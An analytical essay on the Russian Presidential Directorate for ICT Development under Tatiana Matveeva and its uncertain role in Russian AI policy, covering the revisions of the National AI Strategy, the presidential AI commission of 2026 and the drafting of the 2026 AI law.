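# The Russian Presidential Directorate for ICT Development under Tatiana Matveeva and its part in AI policy

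## What the directorate does and where it stands in the Russian state

The Presidential Directorate for the Development of Information and Communication Technology and Communication Infrastructure (the directorate) is a unit of the Russian president's staff. It deals with the internet, telecommunications and the state's digital work. Tatiana Matveeva has headed it since March 2020 and still held the post in October 2026.

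Several institutions make AI policy in Russia. The president approves the National AI Strategy, which sets the country's AI goals until 2030. Ministries spend the money, parliament passes the laws, and a few large companies build the models. The directorate works for the president, mostly doing preparatory work that the public sees little of. How much credit it deserves for Russian AI policy depends first on the powers of such an office.

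### The president's staff and the prime minister's government

Russia's president is separate from its government, which is the cabinet of Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, his deputies and the ministers. The Presidential Administration, which official English texts call the Presidential Executive Office, is the president's own staff. Boris Yeltsin set it up in 1991. The Meduza correspondent Andrey Pertsev explained in *Powerful, but not omnipotent* (2020) that when Russian reporters write that "the Kremlin" wants something, they often mean this body.

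Regulations from 2004 set out the work of the Presidential Administration. According to Pertsev's summary, its staff prepare the president's annual address and the bills he sends to parliament, collect and analyse information on economic, political and legal developments, organise expert research, and check that others carry out the president's decisions. The directorate is one of about twenty departments that share this work.

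A directorate can therefore draft decrees and instructions for the president to sign, advise him on drafts written by others, and follow up on whether the ministries have carried out his instructions. It cannot make the decision itself, since a decree is binding because the president signs it. A directorate also has no power to issue its own regulations and no programme budget.

According to Riddle's *Birds of a feather*, an analysis of the Presidential Administration's senior staff as of September 2018, the Constitution does not set out the Administration's powers, and the president determines its composition by decree. In June 2024 Putin created five new directorates and abolished the one for the State Council, an advisory body that includes the regional governors. According to Pertsev, in *The multiplication of conflicts*, the State Council had not been that directorate's main business.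 This is only one case, but it is a reason not to infer a directorate's duties from its title.

An instruction from early November 2026 shows how work passes from the president to the government. Putin told the government to create a subcommission on keeping IT and communications facilities running without interruption, according to AiF's *Путин поручил создать подкомиссию по бесперебойной работе ИТ и связи* (2026). Somebody on the president's staff presumably drafted the instruction, and the directorate is an obvious candidate. That is a guess based on the subject matter, though, and the same guess could be made about almost every digital decision Putin signs.

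Programme money goes through the government, as with the state programme "Information Society" (2011–2030). The Russian Government's *Паспорт государственной программы (комплексной программы) Российской Федерации Информационное общество*, the document that defines the programme, makes a deputy prime minister its curator and the minister of digital development responsible for carrying it out. No official of the Presidential Administration holds either role. The prime minister chooses the curator, and Mishustin revised the list of curators in November 2026, according to ComNews' *Куратором госпрограммы "Информационное общество" назначен Дмитрий Чернышенко* (2026).

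Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversees digital policy, a portfolio he got back in October 2026. Below him is the Ministry of Digital Development, led by Maksut Shadaev. The Cyber Policy Portal's *Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media of the Russian Federation* describes it as responsible for policy and legal regulation in telecommunications, information technology and personal data. The ministry also manages spending on the state's main digital programmes, including the Data Economy national project. Svetlana Karetskaya oversaw cost allocation and spending on these programmes before Mishustin made her a deputy minister in May 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry department head Karetskaya promoted to deputy minister* (2026).

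Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and is majority-owned by the state, but it is not part of the president's staff or the cabinet. It develops AI models and organises AI Journey, the annual Moscow conference where the president usually announces AI policy.

Accounts differ on how much power the president's staff has in practice. Riddle calls the Administration the dominant state authority and says it supervises the government. Pertsev, whose sources include unnamed people in and around the Administration, says it has enormous influence over parties and elections but does not run the government or choose candidates for the cabinet. He says many key economic and financial decisions are made at meetings of the Security Council, which brings together the country's most senior officials.

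This disagreement matters for AI. Paying for computing power and models looks like economic policy, where the staff have less influence according to Pertsev, while controlling what people read online looks like domestic politics, where both accounts give the staff strong influence. A directorate for information technology deals with both, so neither account applies directly to it.

The name on a Russian bill is also weak evidence of who wrote it. Vyacheslav Volodin ran domestic policy in the Administration before he became speaker of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Riddle reports that he publicly admitted that the Administration had developed some of the laws on messaging services, terrorism and rallies that members of parliament formally submitted. His admission makes hidden drafting plausible in general, but it does not establish that the directorate wrote any particular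 digital bill.

### From e-democracy to communications infrastructure

The directorate grew out of the Presidential Directorate for the Application of Information Technology and the Development of E-Democracy. Andrei Lipov, a communications ministry official, became head of that earlier unit in June 2012, according to Meduza correspondent Maria Kolomychenko (2020) in *The rise of Andrey Lipov*.

Putin approved the older unit's statute by executive order. According to the Presidential Library's *IT and society*, the statute covered information technology in public administration, e-government infrastructure, cooperation between departments, cross-border electronic exchange, the legal status of electronic documents, and government information resources built on cloud computing. It also covered people's safety on information networks, and the staff were to study e-democracy in Russia and abroad,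 monitor modern network technology, and work on intellectual property and new models of media consumption.

Artificial intelligence does not appear in this summary. The closest entries are the use of information technology in public administration and the building of government information resources, since an AI system in a ministry would involve both.

By 2018 the unit had its present name, which refers to communications infrastructure instead of e-democracy. The older unit's list of tasks does not show whether AI is now among the directorate's formal duties. It does suggest that the directorate needed no special mandate to take up AI, because it already advised on information technology in the state under its old name.

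Lipov's work went well beyond the wording of the statute. A former manager of several pro-Kremlin IT projects told Kolomychenko that Lipov supervised exercises to test the Russian internet against outside threats, the creation of registers of banned websites, rules on big data, the replacement of imported technology and various attempts to digitise the government. He also worked on the 2019 "sovereign internet" law, which gave the state the means to manage Russian internet traffic centrally and to cut the national network off from the rest of the world.

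Sergey Grebennikov, then deputy director of the industry association RAEC, described to Kolomychenko how such an official can matter without having the power to decide. When the president says something without fully understanding the issue, Grebennikov said, other members of the staff look for compromises and workarounds, but Lipov did exactly what the president had said and took the toughest approach available. On this view, a directorate has influence because somebody has to choose among several readings of the president's remark before ministries receive an instruction.

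Lipov also reportedly applied pressure outside formal channels. Three anonymous sources with ties to RAEC told Kolomychenko that prosecutors audited the association in late 2014 and early 2015 at Lipov's direct request. RAEC's director confirmed the audit but would not say who had instigated it, and Lipov declined to comment. If the allegation is true, the head of the directorate could at that time get other agencies to act simply by asking, an informal power that would not appear in any statute. But this evidence concerns only Lipov, and later heads may not have worked the same way.

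### Matveeva's appointment and her place in the hierarchy

Lipov left in March 2020 to run Roskomnadzor, the federal regulator of the internet and the media, and Matveeva took over the directorate. Vladimir Logunov, a deputy chief of the directorate since 2012, left the Administration in April and is now a deputy head of Roskomnadzor.

Matveeva arrived at the directorate on 28 March 2020, according to *Russia's Digital Gulag*, a list of people and organisations that the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, wants foreign governments to sanction. Her entry gives no earlier post, so it doesn't help explain her work there in the way that Lipov's years in the communications ministry help explain his.

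It does record that she sits on an interdepartmental working group on digital economy ecosystems and platforms, and that she contributes to strategic planning documents and legislative acts. Both fit the advisory and drafting role of a directorate. The Foundation goes further and gives her "a central role" in shaping state policy on digital infrastructure and information security, but it bases this on her formal duties and the standing of the Presidential Administration under Putin, which would apply equally to anyone else in the post. The Foundation also attributes a state-controlled national internet to policy developed under her leadership, while its entry on Lipov credits him with promoting the sovereign internet law, which parliament passed before she arrived. She may well have extended what he started, but the two entries do not show how much.

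Like every directorate in the Administration, Matveeva's is formally under the Chief of Staff, Anton Vaino, but it is less clear which deputy she reports to. Pertsev's sources describe Vaino as a "first among equals" whose deputies make independent decisions in their own fields, so the deputy above a directorate may matter more to its daily work than Vaino does. In 2018 Riddle listed the units for ICT and communications infrastructure as part of the domestic policy bloc, which First Deputy Chief of Staff Sergei Kiriyenko leads.

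The directorate may now answer to Maxim Oreshkin, a former minister of economic development and former aide to the president, who became a Deputy Chief of Staff on 14 May 2024. The President of Russia's announcement, *Vladimir Putin signed executive orders appointing the Presidential Executive Office* (2024), gives the deputies' titles but not which directorates each supervises. It would be as natural to put a technology unit under Oreshkin, an economist, as to leave it with Kiriyenko, whose field already included the internet.

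The same announcement names three directorate heads because they are also aides to the president. They run the directorates for legal affairs, speechwriting and the control of how officials carry out presidential decisions. Matveeva is not among them, which gives some idea of her rank. Aides prepare proposals for the president in the areas they oversee, so the title matters, but Pertsev's sources put more weight on whether a person can get in to see Putin. A senior title does not guarantee that access. Riddle reports that German Klimenko, the president's adviser on the development of the internet until June 2018, met Putin once in two years.

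### Critical infrastructure and the Russian SIM card

Matveeva's public remarks are the most visible part of her work, and many of them are not about AI. On 19 October 2021 she spoke at Krasnaya Polyana, a resort near Sochi, about critical information infrastructure, the computer systems and networks that services such as power, banking, health care and telecommunications depend on. According to the state news agency TASS, she said this infrastructure should be designed and operated on the basis of "proven domestic solutions", and that developing Russian cryptography would make the country's telecommunications more resilient.

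Her example was a SIM card with Russian encryption. A SIM card stores a secret key and performs the calculation that proves a phone's identity to the mobile network. If the card uses Russian algorithms, operators depend less on foreign cryptography for a step that calls require. Matveeva said that such cards "open up new opportunities for our people". She also said that important concerns of state regulation include the conditions for Russian telecom operators and internet companies, the protection of personal data, and the fight against fraud, cyberbullying and prohibited information.

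The argument depends on the word "proven". Replacing a foreign product removes the risk that a supplier or a hostile state will interfere with it or withdraw it, but adds another risk if the domestic substitute is less mature. Matveeva recognises this second risk by specifying "proven" products, though the TASS report gives no test for when a Russian product counts as proven, and no costs or timetable. She set out a direction for policy, which is about as much as the head of a directorate can offer in public, since others choose the standards and deadlines.

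TASS tends to present Matveeva as the voice of the whole Presidential Administration. When she said at a forum in April 2024 that the Russian internet had 103 million daily users, TASS ran the headline *Runet sees 103 million daily users, says Kremlin*. Pertsev warns against this habit, because Administration officials often give their own views, which Putin and their colleagues have not necessarily agreed to. Matveeva's speeches are therefore much weaker evidence of what the president had decided than of what she argued.

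Policy did move in the direction Matveeva favoured. In April 2022, less than two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Putin created a Security Council commission on technological sovereignty in critical information infrastructure and put Dmitry Medvedev, the council's deputy chairman, in charge. Its tasks included making the facilities technologically independent and equipping them with Russian electronics, according to Interfax's *Medvedev appointed head of commission to ensure Russia's sovereignty* (2022). The war and the sanctions that followed would have pushed any Russian government towards domestic technology, and replacing imports had been part of Lipov's work at the directorate before Matveeva arrived, so the decree is weak evidence that her speech influenced policy.

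## The 2024 revision of the National AI Strategy and the plan to extend it to 2036

Putin approved the National AI Strategy in October 2019, about five months before Matveeva took over the directorate, so any work the unit did on the first edition was under Lipov. She was in charge during the revision of February 2024. The presidential instruction behind that revision assigned the drafting to the Presidential Administration, so her office may have contributed, but the instruction did not say which part of the Administration should do the work.

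### What the 2019 strategy set out

The strategy is attached to Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019, which also ordered the government to create a federal AI project by 15 December 2019, report to the president every year on progress, and set aside money in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy defines AI as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, produce results at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. Its goals are a better standard of living, national security and public order, and a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. To meet them, it sets tasks in research, software, data, hardware, skilled people and regulation.

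For each task, the strategy set goals for 2024 and 2030, almost always without numbers. For example, it called for "substantial growth" by 2024 in citations of Russian AI papers and in registered inventions. The boldest aim was for Russia to have microprocessors by 2024 that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency, and for these to be widely available at home and abroad by 2030. The shortage of AI specialists was also to end by 2030.

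Safety is one of seven principles binding on those who carry out the strategy. It prohibits using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately, and calls for preventing or minimising other harmful effects. A separate principle, transparency, calls for AI whose workings people can explain. The strategy's reason is that people do not trust systems they cannot understand, and low trust could hold the technology back. The strategy also warns that too much regulation could slow AI down considerably. Government bodies could let AI systems take some decisions, but not those that might infringe citizens' rights or those that form part of protecting the security of the population or the state.

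By 2024 Russia had mostly light-touch instruments for putting this into practice. On its page *Regulatory*, the National portal in the field of AI lists 11 experimental legal regimes in driverless transport and health care, which let companies test a technology under relaxed rules. It also describes a code of ethics written in 2021 by experts from the AI Alliance, an association of companies. Under the code, a human is always responsible for the consequences of using AI. The code is voluntary, and 383 organisations had signed it by 2024.

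CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the strategy within weeks of its approval for having vague measures of progress and no concrete deadlines, budget or means of enforcement. The strategy put a government commission on digital development in charge of coordination, but CSET could find no information on who led the commission, which agencies sat on it or whom it reported to.

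The complaint about money is slightly unfair, since the decree did order yearly funding, though it named no sum. The federal AI project later set the funding at 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, according to the National portal in the field of AI's *National strategy*. The portal dates the project's approval to 2021, more than a year after the decree's deadline, which supports CSET's point about enforcement. CSET was right that the measures were vague, and the state did not fix them until 2024.

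### Why Putin revised the strategy

Putin explained the coming revision at AI Journey on 24 November 2023. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* (2023), he said AI was growing so fast that the strategy needed substantial amendments. His first priority was more research on generative AI and large language models. He also told the government and the companies in the AI Alliance that the capacity of Russian supercomputers had to grow at least tenfold. He asked for a way to give Russian scientists access to them, with special terms for students and schoolchildren working on AI.

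President Vladimir Putin signed the amendments on 15 February 2024 as Decree No. 124. They ran to about 40 pages, according to TASS, and add an economic reason for revising the strategy. The decree attributes new challenges for Russian AI to economic changes in 2022 and 2023, including "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". The challenges it lists are a lack of computing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI, too few skilled people and too little innovative research.

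The 2019 strategy had expected all four items on that list to improve by 2024. Sanctions explain the shortage of computing power well, because they cut Russia off from foreign chips. They explain the lack of specialists and research less well, except to the extent that people left the country after the invasion of Ukraine. The decree therefore amounts to an admission that the first edition fell short, though it attributes most of the shortfall to foreign causes.

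DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a note from a legal information service, lists definitions of a dataset, a large generative model, an AI model and strong AI among the additions to the revised text. Large generative models were the main addition, since the 2019 text already defined a dataset and discussed strong AI, meaning a system that could solve many kinds of problem and adapt to new conditions as a person does. The 2019 text described creating such a system as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could do harm as well as good.

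Evgeny Osadchuk works at Digital Economy, a non-profit that links businesses and researchers with the state's digital programmes. *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований* (Osadchuk, 2025) describes what the revised strategy offers researchers. The strategy supports the development and adaptation of large foundation models, which can do many different tasks, and new designs for such models. It also supports conditions for creating strong AI, AI research centres, and the use of AI as a tool in other sciences.

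Osadchuk gives one billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, as the minimum size of a large foundation model. This threshold is low compared with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. It suits Russia, which is short of computing power, because it includes models that developers can train with modest computing resources.

### The targets for 2030

The revision replaced some of the old qualitative aims with numerical targets. TASS reported three targets with their starting values, so the required pace can be calculated.

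| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 | Average yearly increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University graduates in AI, per year | 3,000 | 15,500 | 22.8% |
| Services in AI development and operation, per year | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles | 22.3% |
| Citizens' level of trust in AI | 55% | at least 80% | 3.1 percentage points |

Raising the yearly number of AI graduates from 3,000 in 2022 to 15,500 in 2030 requires average growth of about 22.8% a year. At that rate, Russian universities would produce about 4,500 AI graduates in 2024 and 6,800 in 2026. A bachelor's degree normally takes four years, so students who finish one in 2030 had to start by September 2026. Universities can still add graduates through two-year master's programmes. They can also relabel existing courses as AI courses, which would help to meet the target without changing what students learn.

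The target for services is in roubles, so if it uses current prices, inflation will provide part of the growth. If prices rose by 7% a year, for instance, real growth of about 14% a year would meet it.

The yearly services target is also tiny next to the benefit that officials expect. The updated strategy should have an economic effect of up to 11.2 trillion roubles, according to *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), an event report from Институт развития информационного общества, a Russian institute that studies the information society. That is almost 190 times the yearly target. Even if the 11.2 trillion builds up over several years, nearly all of it has to come from organisations that use AI rather than from sales of AI services. This makes the larger figure hard to check, because checking it means estimating what those organisations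 would have produced without AI.

The national AI portal cites a survey by the Russian Public Opinion Research Center in which 32% of Russians did not trust AI. At most 68% therefore trusted it, well short of 80%. The portal gives no date for the survey, and the decree's 55% may come from a differently worded question, so the two figures cannot be compared to tell whether trust rose.

I would not put much weight on the trust target as a measure of safety either, because a ministry can raise trust by making AI more reliable or by advertising it. The 2019 strategy already included informing the public about the benefits and safety of AI among its measures.

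Putin's tenfold increase in supercomputing is the most demanding figure. Achieving it in the seven years from his speech to 2030 would require growth of 39% a year in an area that, according to the decree, faces foreign restrictions.

### Who prepared the revision

The revision began with an instruction, summarised on the national AI portal, for the Presidential Administration to work with the government and the AI Alliance on a draft decree amending the strategy, partly to widen the use of AI. The instruction probably belongs to the list that Putin approved on 29 January 2023, following the AI Journey conference of November 2022, since the portal's summary opens with the same two items on subsidies and university courses.

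The wording suggests that the president's staff led the drafting, with the government and the companies as partners. This is stronger evidence than the subject matter alone, because it places the drafting inside the Administration. The ICT directorate is a natural choice for a text on AI, but the legal affairs directorate would have a reason to work on any decree, and one of the president's aides could have led the work.

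Neither the instruction nor the accounts of the revision by TASS, Interfax and Osadchuk mention the directorate or Matveeva. She is not known to have commented publicly on the revised text, although she was speaking in public at the time, for example in April 2024 about the number of Russian internet users. Her office may well have written much of the decree. A list of the drafting group or an interview with one of its members could settle the matter, but neither has come to light.

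There is better evidence about who was consulted outside the Administration. Osadchuk writes that Digital Economy's working group on AI took an active part in updating the strategy in 2023. Its members come from business, science, education and the federal executive. The group held 29 meetings and 19 expert sessions that year, totalling about 70 hours, according to the organisation's own report, АНО «Цифровая экономика» (2023). The report also lists expert review of national strategic documents among the group's results, along with monitoring of the federal AI project, analysis and events.

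Both accounts come from the organisation that hosts the group, which has an interest in making the group look influential. Neither identifies a passage or target that the group supplied. The AI Alliance had a formal role in the drafting and more at stake, because its member companies were helping to write a policy that promises support to companies like them.

The government was responsible for carrying out the strategy. In July 2023, some months after the instruction to draft the decree, it set up a headquarters to speed up and check work on the president's AI instructions, according to *Operational headquarters* on the National portal in the field of AI. The headquarters brought together the heads of digital transformation in federal bodies, business representatives and academics. The Presidential Administration normally checks such work, so the government was either helping it or duplicating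 its work.

The amending decree set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI development in wider state plans, according to Werner (2024) in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*. On 30 May 2024 Chernyshenko chaired a session on fundamental AI research at the government's Coordination Center.

Later that year, at AI Journey, the deputy prime minister announced a new selection of research centres for 2025. They were to work on large foundation models for the economy, conditions for strong AI, and AI for everyday use, according to HSE University's *HSE'S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*. The first two areas closely follow the research provisions that Osadchuk describes, so the programme fairly clearly put that part of the revised strategy into practice.

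### The proposal to extend the strategy to 2036

Putin proposed another update at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, where he appeared with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, according to Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026). The new edition would run to 2036, six years beyond the current one. In 2023 he had justified the previous revision by citing the rise of generative AI, but this time he focused on autonomous systems. Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) reports him saying that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of independence and should spread to every area of the economy and people's lives.

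Putin argued that, besides having advanced products, leading countries would need to get people and autonomous systems working together as smoothly as possible, and reorganise management, production, the economy and the social sphere around that. The speech also covered domestic models and regulation, as Izvestia reported in *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026).

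Putin wanted a national action plan along with the strategy, but reports differ on what he proposed to do with the plan. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as proposing to "approve" it, while Kommersant paraphrases him as proposing to "adjust" it. The direct quotation is better evidence and suggests the plan had not yet been formally approved.

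In the quoted remarks, he did not set a deadline or assign the task to anyone. The AI commission would be an obvious choice, since Putin announced it in April 2026 to develop AI strategy and coordinate the work, according to gmt8press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026). The Presidential Administration would be another, because it had the task last time.

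The previous revision suggests a rough timetable. About two months passed between AI Journey 2022 and the list of instructions, and another year passed before Putin signed the decree. At the same pace, instructions naming the drafters would appear in late January 2027 and the new strategy in early 2028. The 2030 targets would then have two years left, and the drafters could replace them before anyone had to report whether Russia had met them. The 2024 revision had similar timing, since the first strategy's interim aims fell due that year.

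## The presidential AI commission and who coordinates AI policy

On the day Putin proposed extending the strategy, he replaced one of the two chairs of the AI commission, the body most likely to coordinate the work. The commission originated at AI Journey a year earlier, when Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration on 19 November 2025 to create a headquarters to lead the AI industry. According to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), by the law firm KKMP, Putin thought the government's existing analytical centre for AI, formally under the Ministry of Digital Development, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results.

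He probably meant the AI development centre that the government had decided to create in June 2025. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025), its job was to pick out successful AI products, help others copy them, and align the efforts of the state, business and the regions. Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister and chief of the government staff, was to coordinate its work. The government had also set up a headquarters for the president's AI instructions in July 2023, so Putin was asking for a third coordinating body in less than three years.

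In the same speech he told the government and the regional heads to draw up a national plan for introducing generative AI. By 2030 all key industries were to use AI products, and most management and production processes were to use AI assistants and agents. The written instruction followed on 3 January 2026 and covers AI technologies in general, at federal and regional level, for 2027 to 2030.

### The decree and the members

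Putin signed the decree creating the AI commission on 26 February 2026, and it took effect that day, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). The April date that gmt8press gives for his announcement is therefore too late. Putin did meet officials and IT companies at the Kremlin that month to discuss AI, but the commission already formally existed.

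The commission's first task is to coordinate the federal authorities, the central bank, the regions and other organisations that develop or introduce AI. It must also devise measures to secure Russia's technological leadership. These should cover foundation models, advanced services, computing power, electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) reports that the commission must also analyse the "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate the response.

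These terms of reference are broad, but neither account mentions a budget or the power to give ministries orders. The commission's influence comes largely from its members. The original co-chairs were Grigorenko for the government and Maxim Oreshkin, the Deputy Chief of Staff, for the Presidential Administration. Meduza also lists the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development, along with Alexander Bortnikov, director of the FSB security service, and Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, and Tigran Khudaverdyan of the technology company Yandex represent business.

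Matveeva is not on Meduza's list, but the list is only a selection of well-known names and could easily omit a directorate head, so her membership is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed, and more important, who prepares the commission's agenda and papers and follows up its decisions. None of the news coverage identifies Matveeva as the commission's secretary or the directorate as doing this work. The commission's full membership list and statute are the places to check both points.

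### The meetings of May and July 2026

The commission first met on 15 May 2026, eleven weeks after the decree, at the Presidential Administration. According to the Kremlin's report, the participants discussed international cooperation and how to promote Russian AI abroad, and took several practical decisions on this, which the report does not describe. They also reviewed progress on the national plan. The participants said that the products of Sberbank and Yandex are among the best in the world, but this claim carries less weight because both companies have people on the commission.

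The second meeting was due in June but took place on 15 July, and Oreshkin and Grigorenko chaired it again. The photo captions in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) identify the ministers of finance, digital development, and industry and trade. Gref and Khudaverdyan also attended, as did Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region, and Tatyana Kim, who runs the online marketplace Wildberries. No caption names Matveeva, but several read only "participants", so she may have attended.

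The July meeting reviewed proposals on introducing AI. Afterwards Grigorenko said that officials had prepared indicators of AI adoption for 19 sectors, from finance and public administration to tourism and agriculture, and that more than 350 agencies and organisations were discussing them. In the remarks quoted by Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, he did not say whether the commission had adopted the indicators.

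He did say that they would emphasise real effects, such as higher profits and revenue and lower costs. That is a better test than the one Putin set for the regions in November 2025, when he wanted the pace of AI adoption to become the most important indicator in their annual digital ranking, because a governor can raise the pace by buying software that nobody uses. Profits are harder to fake this way, but they depend on many things besides AI, so somebody still has to estimate how much of a change is due to AI.

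The commission does not appear to have met again by early December.

### The government's subcommittee and the regions

The ministers and company heads on the presidential commission meet every couple of months and cannot do the detailed work, so the government has a subcommittee on AI. Mishustin approved its membership on 6 March 2026, and Grigorenko led it as well. The subcommittee sets priorities for introducing AI, reconciles the work of the ministries, and plans data centres and state support, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026). It also develops the criteria for Russian AI models. This may be its most valuable task for companies, because under the 2026 AI law such criteria help decide which models can receive state support. KKMP describes the presidential commission as the "unified headquarters" of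 the system and the subcommittee as an internal headquarters for the government.

The regions contribute to federal policy separately, through the State Council's commission on the data economy, which Vorobyov chairs. The AI commission coordinates policy from the centre, while Vorobyov's commission mostly collects what governors have tried and proposes it for use elsewhere. At its meeting on 6 February 2026, Vorobyov said its task was to find successful practices that others could copy. He also called for AI maturity standards for each industry and for registers of effective AI products that would be mandatory in fields such as health care, housing and transport, according to IIS (2026), the institute that studies the information society.

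His other requests show what governors need from Moscow. Governors wanted to know where they could use open-source AI and where they had to use a sovereign model. Many regions also had to rent data centre space, and a federal programme to share the cost of building data centres was under discussion. A governor can report such problems to the State Council, but solving them depends on federal law and funding.

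Almost three weeks before the decree, Dyumin told the same meeting that Putin had ordered the creation of the AI commission. Dyumin is a presidential aide and the State Council's secretary, and has seats in both bodies. Neither Oreshkin nor anyone from the directorate is reported to have spoken at the meeting.

At another meeting of Vorobyov's commission, on 24 June, Grigorenko said the government had set nearly 200 targets for introducing AI in 13 sectors in 2026, with 20 federal bodies responsible for meeting them. IIS reports that these bodies enter their own results into a state information system, and that the government's Analytical Center and a second state centre then verify them. The check is useful because agencies have a reason to overstate their own results. Under this system, the government, not the president's staff, runs the day-to-day monitoring of AI adoption.

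The founding decree also ordered regional leaders to create their own AI commissions by 1 June 2026. These commissions coordinate the introduction of AI in their regions and send proposals to the federal level, which overlaps with the work of Vorobyov's commission. Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России* reports that 89 regions had a commission by November, according to Chernyshenko's office. That is every region by Russia's own count, which includes the Ukrainian territories it has annexed. The figure is little indication of how much the commissions do.

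Vorobyov connects several of these bodies. He chairs the State Council commission, belongs to the government's subcommittee and attended the AI commission's July meeting. Until October 2026, Grigorenko was a stronger link because he co-chaired the AI commission, led the subcommittee and oversaw the digital ministry.

### Grigorenko leaves and Chernyshenko takes over

On 19 October 2026 Mishustin announced that Grigorenko would leave the government. Irina Okladnikova, the first deputy finance minister, was to replace him. CNews (2026), a Russian IT news site, reported that two people close to the Presidential Administration called this one of Mishustin's most unexpected personnel decisions. The prime minister's press secretary said that Grigorenko had asked to move to another job and that Putin and Mishustin had supported the request. Grigorenko became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management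 board.

Okladnikova did not inherit his digital work, which Mishustin gave to Chernyshenko on 30 October. Chernyshenko had overseen the field before and was already responsible for tourism and youth policy. His new duties include the Data Economy national project, the digital development of public administration and, as Vesti (2026) reports, state policy on introducing and using AI. He also took over the government's AI subcommittee, according to Life.ru (2026).

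The presidential commission took longer to change because Putin, not Mishustin, chooses its members. Kommersant reported that Putin signed a decree on 26 November that removed Grigorenko and made Chernyshenko co-chair in his place. Grigorenko had therefore remained the government's co-chair for almost four weeks after the digital portfolio changed hands, although he had left the government. Since the decree, the co-chairs have been Oreshkin and Chernyshenko.

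The change may affect the strategy. In November Chernyshenko said that the strategy's provisions would soon be updated. He called the economic effect of 11.2 trillion roubles its key indicator, though that effect is hard to check.

### What the commission means for the directorate

The AI commission arguably moved coordination of AI policy to a level above Matveeva. Putin gave the task to a group of ministers, security chiefs and company heads, with a Deputy Chief of Staff as one of its leaders. The detailed work went to the government's subcommittee and the Analytical Center. Putin had objected that the old centre lacked administrative resources, and that objection would apply at least as well to Matveeva's directorate, which cannot issue regulations or run a budget.

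These facts do not show that the directorate lost a coordinating role in AI policy, because there is no evidence that it had one before 2026. The 2019 strategy had put a government commission in charge of coordination, and the bodies of 2023 and 2025 also belonged to the government.

The same history supports a more favourable reading for the directorate. The government used to coordinate AI policy alone, but the Presidential Administration now co-chairs the commission. Through Oreshkin, it has a formal say on computing power and electricity supply, the kind of economic question on which, by Pertsev's account, the president's staff have less influence. Oreshkin also needs people to prepare the meetings and follow up on them, and if the directorate did this work, it could shape what ministers discuss without having a vote.

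Matveeva would gain from this only if Oreshkin gave the work to her directorate, and it is not clear that she reports to him. He could use an economic unit instead, or let Chernyshenko's staff prepare the papers, since they have to prepare the subcommittee's anyway. The change of co-chair doesn't help her much either. Oreshkin has been on the commission since the start, which gives the Administration some advantage in continuity, but Chernyshenko already knew the digital portfolio from running it earlier and needed the president's staff less than a newcomer would have.

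The first reading is clearly right about who makes the decisions, since the commission's members have far more authority than the head of a directorate. The second is a reasonable guess about who might do the drafting, but it fits the Presidential Administration as a whole better than Matveeva, who is not named in the accounts of either meeting.

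## Matveeva's remarks on regulation and the AI law of 2026

Matveeva is not named in the accounts of the AI commission, but she has spoken publicly about the 2026 AI law. On 9 October 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported her saying at the Global Digital Forum that work on the law's by-laws was under way. The law leaves most of the hard questions to these by-laws.

### From voluntary rules to a law

Russia's earlier approach relied on encouragement. In August 2020 the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. It favoured rules that help the technology develop and reserved restrictions for uses with a high risk of harm. The voluntary ethics code followed in 2021, and in 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development drafted a new concept.

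The government began work on a framework law in early 2026. Grigorenko's office promised a "flexible" approach, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). Restrictions would mainly cover health care, education, the courts and public safety, where mistakes do the most damage. Ordinary businesses would face no new requirements for now, except in critical infrastructure.

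The draft that the ministry published on 18 March was stricter than this suggested. It required the two categories of Russian AI, sovereign and national models, to come entirely from Russian developers and use data from Russian sources, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). The draft also covered content labelling and liability for deepfakes. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal agencies would have checked the security of a third category, "trusted" models.

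Businesses objected, and by May the government had dropped the limits on training data, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Experts from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation found that parts of the original draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. In *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Denuo attributes much of the rewrite to this criticism. The drafters removed a ban on cross-border AI services, the trusted category, the rules on liability and the rules on who owns works made by AI.

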